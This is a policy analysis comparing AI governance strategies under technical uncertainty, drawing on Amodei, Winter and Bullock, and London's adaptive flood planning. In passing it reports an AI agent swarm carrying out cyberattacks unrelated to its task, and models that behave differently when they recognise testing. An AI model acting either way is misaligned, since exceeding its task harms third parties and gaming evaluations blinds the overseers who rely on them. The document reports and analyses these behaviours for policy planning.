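| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary |
| Continuity of society | Build remote, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe |

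Deterrence here is stricter than MAIM, because the United States would have to stop its own work too. The choice among the seven depends on five uncertainties:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buying time and building defences look better | Faster development looks better |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Building and using advanced AI looks better | Restraint, or some other protection for humanity, looks better |
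| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for a country that can keep its lead | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes by controlling technology? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some developers can press ahead while others hold back |

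Several of these depend on the three technical questions. For instance, rapid self-improvement makes a decisive lead more likely, and low running costs make it harder to suppress anyone's programme. But whether countries can agree to hold back is mostly a political question, and researchers can't answer it by measuring models.

The strategy has four components. The government would invest in AI safety, human control over AI and a fair distribution of its benefits. It would build the means to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, verify possible agreements and regulate the technology. It would reform its defence and intelligence agencies. And it would help citizens, companies and officials to respond, including by writing emergency plans. An earlier RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), similarly calls for a security architecture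 that keeps rivals stable enough to make a good relationship between people and AI possible.

Much of this spending would be useful under several strategies. For example, a reliable way to count another country's chips would help with both a moratorium and co-development. But a country can't keep every option open, because preparing for one can rule out another. If the United States built up its ability to suppress Chinese AI projects, China might refuse to pool computing power with it later. Keeping several options open costs least when they need the same things, such as expertise and monitoring.

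Clark thinks the United States is pursuing something close to acceleration and compares this to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

The AGI Rideout strategy addresses the fear that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or attack. If AI improves itself rapidly, however, a rival's weapons might improve faster than the means to counter them.

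### Resilience

Most of the policies described so far act on AI models or their developers. Resilience measures act later, on what an attacker does with a model's help. To cause an epidemic, for example, an attacker needs instructions, materials, a working pathogen and enough time for it to spread. A model's safeguards mainly affect the instructions, and society can still deny the attacker the other three after those safeguards fail.

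Companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether an attacker got instructions from an AI model stripped of its safeguards or from a textbook. But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, so a voluntary scheme covering 95% of companies may stop only careless people.

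Disease surveillance, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses, gives health officials more time. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means responding when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. Vaccines still take months to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December. This was very fast and saved a great many lives, but by then the virus had already killed more than a million people. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation help in the meantime, and officials can prepare them without predicting which disease will come.

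In cybersecurity, the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, for example, gave selected organisations a chance to fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. But a fix protects no one until people install it. The WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it exploited.

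Suppose 1 million machines have a flaw, and each month half of those still vulnerable get the fix (invented figures). If open-weight models take six months to catch up, about 16,000 machines will still be vulnerable by then. If they take two months, 250,000 will be. Rapid self-improvement could shorten the delay, but it could also lengthen it if only the leading developer had AI good enough to speed up its research.

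The evidence for resilience therefore comes mostly from ordinary diseases and hackers. That evidence is fairly good for AI-assisted hacking, because Britain's cyber agency thought standard security practice could prevent nearly all such attacks it had seen. It is weaker for engineered diseases, which could spread faster than natural ones or evade existing vaccines.

Better defences can be expensive, but they might not have to reduce risk by much to be worth the money. If a programme cost $10 billion a year and a severe pandemic would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented), the programme would break even by reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. Funding such a programme is harder than justifying it. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that resilience requires governments, industry and civil society to work together. Jackson (2026) argues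 in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, not just a safety measure.

### How the measures do under each answer

Resilience is worth most when many people can use a dangerous model. A simple formula shows why:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attacker has a 1% chance of success and each success does 100 units of damage. A resilience programme costs 10 units and halves both the chance and the damage, so it removes three-quarters of the expected harm. The number of attackers depends on running costs and safeguards.

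| Running costs | Safeguards | Attackers | Harm without programme | Net benefit of programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Removable | 1,000 | 1,000 | 740 |
| Low | Durable | 50 | 50 | 27.5 |
| High | Removable | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| High | Durable | 2 | 2 | −8.5 |

The programme loses money only when running costs are high and safeguards are durable. That loss would disappear if protection against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals were worth at least 8.5.

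The next table compares resilience with the other measures. These verdicts are reasoned judgements.

| Measures | Running costs | Safeguards | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, audits and whistleblower protection | Useful either way, but small developers are harder to find if costs are low | Useful either way, but reveal little about who has downloaded a model | More valuable if rapid, provided that reports are frequent |
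| Expert staff and testing | Useful either way | Useful either way, since staff can test whether safeguards hold | Useful either way, but there may be too few staff if it is rapid |
| Updatable rules and powers held in reserve | Work better if costs are high and there are few companies to regulate | Too late for published models if removable | May be too slow if rapid |
| Resilience | Most valuable if low | Most valuable if removable | Needed more if rapid, but less likely to be ready |

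Measures that build a government's information and expertise lose the least value if it guesses wrong about the technical facts. They also help it find out what those facts are, which improves its other policies. They are useful even when incomplete. A half-negotiated treaty has no effect, but a testing office with half its planned staff can still examine the most dangerous models.

### Powers that a government might misuse

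Capable regulators might regulate too much. Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may start to see problems everywhere, and that governments could use AI powers to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They give the example of a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to force changes to a model quickly.

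The government's existing powers can also be blunt. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), government action made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A regulator with good information and a range of milder responses might not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting models down.

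Winter and Bullock deal with the danger of abuse partly by leaving emergency powers out of their plan. They also want elected politicians to oversee regulators, and suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. A government probably couldn't oppress people just by being good at testing models. But leaving out emergency powers also makes the plan weaker, because if a test showed that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, the staff who ran it might have no legal power to stop the developer.

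A government may also never need what it builds. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The government would already have spent the money, and some of the experts could have done more useful work elsewhere. Supporters can reasonably compare this to paying for insurance.

### Measures that everyone accepts may be too weak

Winter and Bullock argue that even people who want stricter rules should support their proposals, because a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, backs up their political judgement. The strictest American state proposals failed to gain support, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

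But a law that mirrors existing practice may not change much. It can stop a company from dropping its precautions and make a careless competitor adopt them, but it doesn't add precautions that no company wants. The White House accord on superintelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

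Regret shows how much we could lose by stopping at measures like these. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a danger would cause a loss of 100 if it is real. Reporting and expertise cost 1 and reduce the loss to 90, while stricter rules cost 10 and reduce it to 20.

| Policy | Regret if the danger isn't real | Regret if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Reporting and expertise only | 1 | 61 |
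| Stricter rules | 10 | 0 |

Reporting and expertise waste very little if the danger isn't real, but fall far short if it is. A government using minimax regret would choose the stricter rules. But this assumes the rules would work, and a government without information and expertise is more likely to write bad ones.

### Amodei's case for going further

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that policies that preserve options, such as transparency laws and export controls, "are not enough". Anthropic had supported such laws because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take, and a detailed law might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Amodei thinks this changed when Mythos proved that AI models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, with biological risks possibly next. Amodei also thought the early steps policymakers were taking were at least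 a year behind the technology.

The essay proposes regulating advanced AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent experts would test models for four dangers, which The Decoder lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw it after release. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also proposes public investment in resilience to biological attacks and cyberattacks.

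This plan shares the weaknesses of compute thresholds and of rules that take effect at release. It works best when a few large companies keep the most capable models on their own servers, where an agency can have them withdrawn. The revenue and spending tests could also miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Amodei has since gone further, largely because of rapid self-improvement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to its task. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Slowing down might give researchers another year or two to study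 current models.

The September plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, shared limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then set out five principles for legislation in November:

- Developers must assess their models' risks.
- Models must undergo testing and audits.
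- Evaluators must work inside the companies.
- Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.
- The overall pace of progress must allow time for safety work.

Evaluators inside a company could see models before release, a stage that the June plan's power to block or withdraw releases didn't address. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

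Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. That is a good reason for legislators, not companies, to set limits on the pace of development, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

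Winter and Bullock published their essay seven weeks before Amodei's June proposal, but several of their arguments apply to it. They oppose licensing schemes that would let companies develop only systems already proven safe, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Amodei's proposal is milder, since it would test models that already exist. Winter and Bullock also concede that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, so they and Amodei disagree largely about whether that point has been reached.

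By July, Bullock was calling for federal legislation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate since Anthropic announced Mythos. Bullock calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

A power to block models would still depend on the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a rival proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. It found that the plan specified how it would override state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on. Policymakers would have to create much of this. Anthropic's plan needs the same things, so if Congress passed it, the new agency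 would spend its first months hiring people who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

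## How can policies with different weak points be combined into one plan?

Several policies protect a government better than its best policy alone, but only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. The table rates seven policies in each of the eight cases. "Works" means that a policy does most of what its supporters want, "weak" that it helps but leaves much of the danger, and "fails" that it achieves little for its cost. The ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

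| Running costs, safeguards, self-improvement | Compute thresholds | Chip and cloud controls | Security for weights | Limits on open release | If-then commitments | Verified slowdown | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, durable, gradual | Weak | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Weak | Works |
| Low, durable, rapid | Fails | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fails | Weak |
| Low, removable, gradual | Weak | Fails | Works | Works | Weak | Weak | Works |
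| Low, removable, rapid | Fails | Fails | Weak | Weak | Fails | Fails | Weak |
| High, durable, gradual | Works | Works | Weak | Fails | Works | Weak | Weak |
| High, durable, rapid | Weak | Works | Weak | Weak | Weak | Works | Fails |
| High, removable, gradual | Works | Works | Weak | Works | Works | Weak | Works |
| High, removable, rapid | Weak | Works | Weak | Weak | Weak | Works | Weak |

Chip and cloud controls include export rules and checks on who rents computing power. The table leaves out reporting duties and expert staff, which keep most of their value in every case. It also leaves out racing and threats of sabotage, which are hard to combine with the other policies.

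### How the three answers interact

Even if people can strip a published model's safeguards, chip and cloud controls still work against large attacks when the model is expensive to run, because such attacks need a lot of computing power. Suppose a criminal group wants to run 1,000 hacking agents for a week. At $50 an hour for each agent, this costs $8.4 million, and a cloud company has a good chance of noticing the customer. At five cents an hour, it costs $8,400. (These prices are invented.) The controls don't stop someone who needs only a few good answers about a weapon, and the protection is temporary. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman and Bye found, $50 would become five cents in about two years and eight months.

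When costs are low and safeguards can be removed, small groups can run dangerous models on hardware that nobody monitors. Restricting model releases and securing weights can delay this, but after that, protection depends mostly on resilience. If AI self-improvement is rapid, defences that would be ready in time at today's pace of progress may not be.

Rapid self-improvement combined with high running costs favours whoever has the most computing power, because more chips allow more AI researchers and more experiments. Chip controls are therefore especially valuable to the leading country, but they don't restrain its own top developer, which could become dangerously powerful. A verified slowdown deals with both problems, and inspectors can find the large data centres that such research needs. But if running costs are low, a hidden project can run many AI researchers on a few chips, so the slowdown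 fails.

### When two policies cover each other

In the table, compute thresholds and a verified slowdown fail in the same two cases, when running costs are low and self-improvement is rapid, even though they look like very different policies. Both depend on dangerous AI needing enough hardware for officials to find it. If a government thinks there is a 25% chance of being in one of those two cases, it should also expect a 25% chance that both policies will fail. An official who treated the failures as independent would multiply 25% by 25% and underestimate the risk at about 6%.

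Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about technical methods for making AI safe. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods all fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that fit easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses, because they rely on the same training process. AI debate and representation engineering made a more promising pair. In debate, two systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Their only shared weakness was that a model might apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.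 Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody yet knows whether the two methods can work together in a leading model.

Of the seven policies, resilience pairs well with chip and cloud controls. They never both fail in the same case, and at least one works in six of the eight cases. In the other two, which combine low running costs with rapid self-improvement, both are weak at best. Counting cases this way helps find gaps but doesn't measure how likely each gap is.

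The worst case combines low running costs, removable safeguards and rapid self-improvement. Four of the seven policies then fail, and none fully works. No policy fully works if safeguards are durable instead, but the safeguards then hold back most attackers. In the worst case, a government can only slow the spread of dangerous models by securing weights and limiting releases, and rely on defences it has already built. It would have little time to build more, so it has to pay for these measures before it knows which case it is in.

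Some of the verdicts are debatable. If export controls speed up China's own chipmaking, as Jensen Huang and others argue, they might be only weak in the case where costs are high, safeguards are durable and progress is gradual, because China would have time to replace the missing chips. The pair would then work in five cases instead of six, but adding if-then commitments, which work in the lost case, would bring the total back to six. A government that already had all three policies wouldn't need to change its plan.

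It would matter more if engineered diseases could spread faster than any realistic defence, because resilience would then fail in the worst case too. A government could rely only on keeping dangerous models from spreading, which would justify much stricter limits on release and more spending on security, even if these measures considerably harmed useful research.

### Planning to change course

A government can keep some policies in reserve instead of using them all at once. Dung and Mai suggest doing this with some safety methods, for when conditions change, and planners in other fields have worked out how to do it with policies.

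Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners take an existing plan and list the assumptions behind it, then look for those that are both important to the plan and likely to fail. For each one they define three things:

- A signpost is an event or measurement that shows the assumption is weakening.
- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, or less likely if the planners would prefer it to fail.
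- A hedging action prepares for the assumption failing anyway.

In a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrated these steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so the forecast is a signpost. It also assumes that a table will be free, and booking one is a shaping action. The last assumption is that an unreliable car will start, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend theirs is a hedging action.

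The method can uncover assumptions that planners didn't know they were making. In 1987 it showed that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in advanced long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. In late 2000 it showed a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar warns that the method isn't useful for planning from scratch, because it needs an existing plan to criticise. Proving that a planning method works is also hard, because nobody can count the surprises it prevented.

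For chip controls, the method would start from the assumption that a rival needs many advanced chips. The cost of running a leading model would be a signpost, closing smuggling routes would be a shaping action, and strengthening power grids against cyberattack would be a hedging action. Kritik Bakış points out that policymakers' decisions can also influence which AI future emerges, at least on the margins. Paying for research on durable safeguards, for example, makes the worst of the eight cases less likely.

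Haasnoot and co-authors pay more attention to timing in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). In their approach, planners commit to some short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. The planners assume that every policy may eventually reach a tipping point, a condition beyond which it no longer meets its goal. They first work out this condition, then use scenarios to estimate when it might occur. If a forecast changes, they need to revise only the estimated date.

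The planners then draw the possible sequences of policies like the lines on a metro map, and mark where a government could switch policies and which steps would rule out later ones. The signal to switch has to come early enough for the government to prepare the next policy and put it into effect before the tipping point.

### How London plans for rising seas

London has used this kind of plan for its flood defences since 2012. Nobody knows how far the sea will rise this century. Building too little would be dangerous, while building too much would waste money and spoil the riverside. The defences protect 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year review of the evidence.

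The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, closes when a dangerously high tide is coming. The agency that runs it has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. As the sea rises, the gates will have to close more often. Raising the river walls upstream postpones the tipping point at which closures exceed the limit, because the agency can then let higher tides through.

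Officials check ten indicators every five years, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and revise the whole plan every ten. The plan sets how high the defences must be at each stage, but the deadline can move earlier or later as the projections change.

The biggest decision is what to do about the barrier itself. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including upgrading the barrier, building a new one downstream and storing flood water on marshes. The agency must choose by 2040 for the new defences to be working by 2070. Until then, it intends to secure the land each option would need, although it will use only some of that land.

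The first full revision brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, and the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, planners originally favoured two of the barrier options but now keep all of them open because their costs and benefits have become much closer. A government that had started building its preferred option in 2012 would have lost the chance to reconsider.

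The signals are noisy. The barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but it closed more than ten times in only two other years between its opening in 1982 and mid-2020. Treating one bad winter as a trigger would have started construction far too early. The agency found no statistically significant rise in closures by 2020, so it uses projected water levels to estimate when the barrier will reach the limit. The rise in sea level is easier to see. It averaged 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018, but 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018.

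The plan also depends on people the agency doesn't control. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. An old law lets it repair neglected walls in London and bill the owners, but farther out it has no express power to make owners do the work. A plan for AI would face this problem on a larger scale, because private companies own the models and most of the data centres.

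### A sketch of an adaptive plan for AI

AI changes much faster than the sea, so officials would have to check their indicators every few months instead of every five years. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that several prominent governance frameworks already include ways to revise them, but that this works only if policymakers keep getting current information. Policymakers also have to allow for sudden changes that spread quickly to connected systems.

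A government could begin with measures that help in many of the cases. It would require reporting, hire expert staff, help developers protect their weights, test safeguards before weights are published and strengthen defences against disease and hacking. It would also draft the laws for each later response in advance, so that it would only have to make a decision when a trigger was reached. The table gives an example of what might follow. Its trigger levels are illustrative, and experts would need to set them in a real plan.

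| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response | When to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one successful cyberattack with the cheapest suitable model | Below $25,000 | Fund urgent software repairs and stop relying on cloud checks | Ordinary defences stop nearly all test attacks for a year |
| Cost of stripping the safeguards from a model awaiting release | Below $100,000 | Withhold the weights and give access only to vetted users | Three generations of models withstand a $10 million attempt |
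| Pace of AI progress at two or more companies | Over three times the 2025 pace for six months | Require outside checks before a new model does AI research, and seek shared limits with rivals | Below 1.5 times the 2025 pace for a year |
| Share of a rival's AI chips that it makes itself | Over half | Offer to ease export controls in return for inspections | Ease them in stages as inspections succeed |

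The first trigger shows why a warning has to come well before the danger. Suppose attacks become a serious threat when each success costs $1,000, and the response takes nine months. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they will fall about sevenfold in those nine months, so the trigger should be about $7,000. If they fall 75-fold a year, as they can just after a new ability appears, the trigger should be about $25,000. The browser attacks made with an open-weight model already cost less than either trigger, at about $1,000 each, so a government following this plan should be responding to that kind of attack now.

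METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic falls between the levels for tightening and relaxing the rules on self-improvement. The plan uses two levels because, with only one, small changes in the estimate could repeatedly switch the rules on and off.

The plan requires more evidence to relax a rule than to tighten it, because some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, can't be undone. But every restriction also needs a realistic way to end. Otherwise, developers have less reason to improve their safeguards, and people who would accept a temporary rule may oppose the restriction from the start.

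### Disputed triggers and clashing policies

AI developers and rival governments may gain by distorting the measurements, whereas nobody gains by making the Thames look lower than it is. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and not the product of deliberate deception. A developer could avoid the trigger for self-improvement by keeping its best models for internal use and giving evaluators weaker ones. A rival government could exaggerate its chip production to get export controls lifted. Models that recognise when they are being tested can also distort the results by behaving differently.

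Using two independent measurements helps, but the government must still decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the government acts only when both agree, it has false alarms 4% of the time but catches only 64% of real dangers. If it acts on either one, it catches 96% but has false alarms 36% of the time. It could respond to one alarm with cheap, reversible steps, such as more tests, and wait for both before taking an expensive one. When the possible harm is irreversible, it may have to take the expensive step after a single alarm.

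Someone also has to keep taking the measurements. Mengesha cautions that without steady funding, live monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that give no useful warning. Companies may also resist precise triggers, because vague ones give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Policies that look complementary can interfere with each other. Tighter chip controls may make a rival less willing to accept the inspections that a slowdown requires. Strict limits on open models may deprive independent researchers of tools for finding software flaws, which would weaken resilience. Very tight security for model weights can keep evaluators from checking the models.

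Emergency plans can also clash. Mengesha points out that organisations planning separately may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. During a cyberattack, for example, a cloud company might plan to shut down a suspicious account immediately while the police plan to keep it open and trace its owner. A joint exercise could reveal the conflict before a real attack.

A government that can't afford two policies in full could fund half of each, but half a policy may be worth much less than half the whole. Suppose it can afford either a full inspection system, which prevents a loss of 80 if running costs are high and nothing if they are low, or a full resilience programme, which does the reverse. If the two cases are equally likely, either programme alone prevents 40 on average. Splitting the money would be better on average if two half-sized programmes together prevented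 50 in either case. But if half an inspection system misses most hidden data centres and half a resilience programme leaves most hospitals exposed, the split might prevent only 20. The government would then do better on average to fund one programme fully, though it would have no protection if it chose the wrong one.
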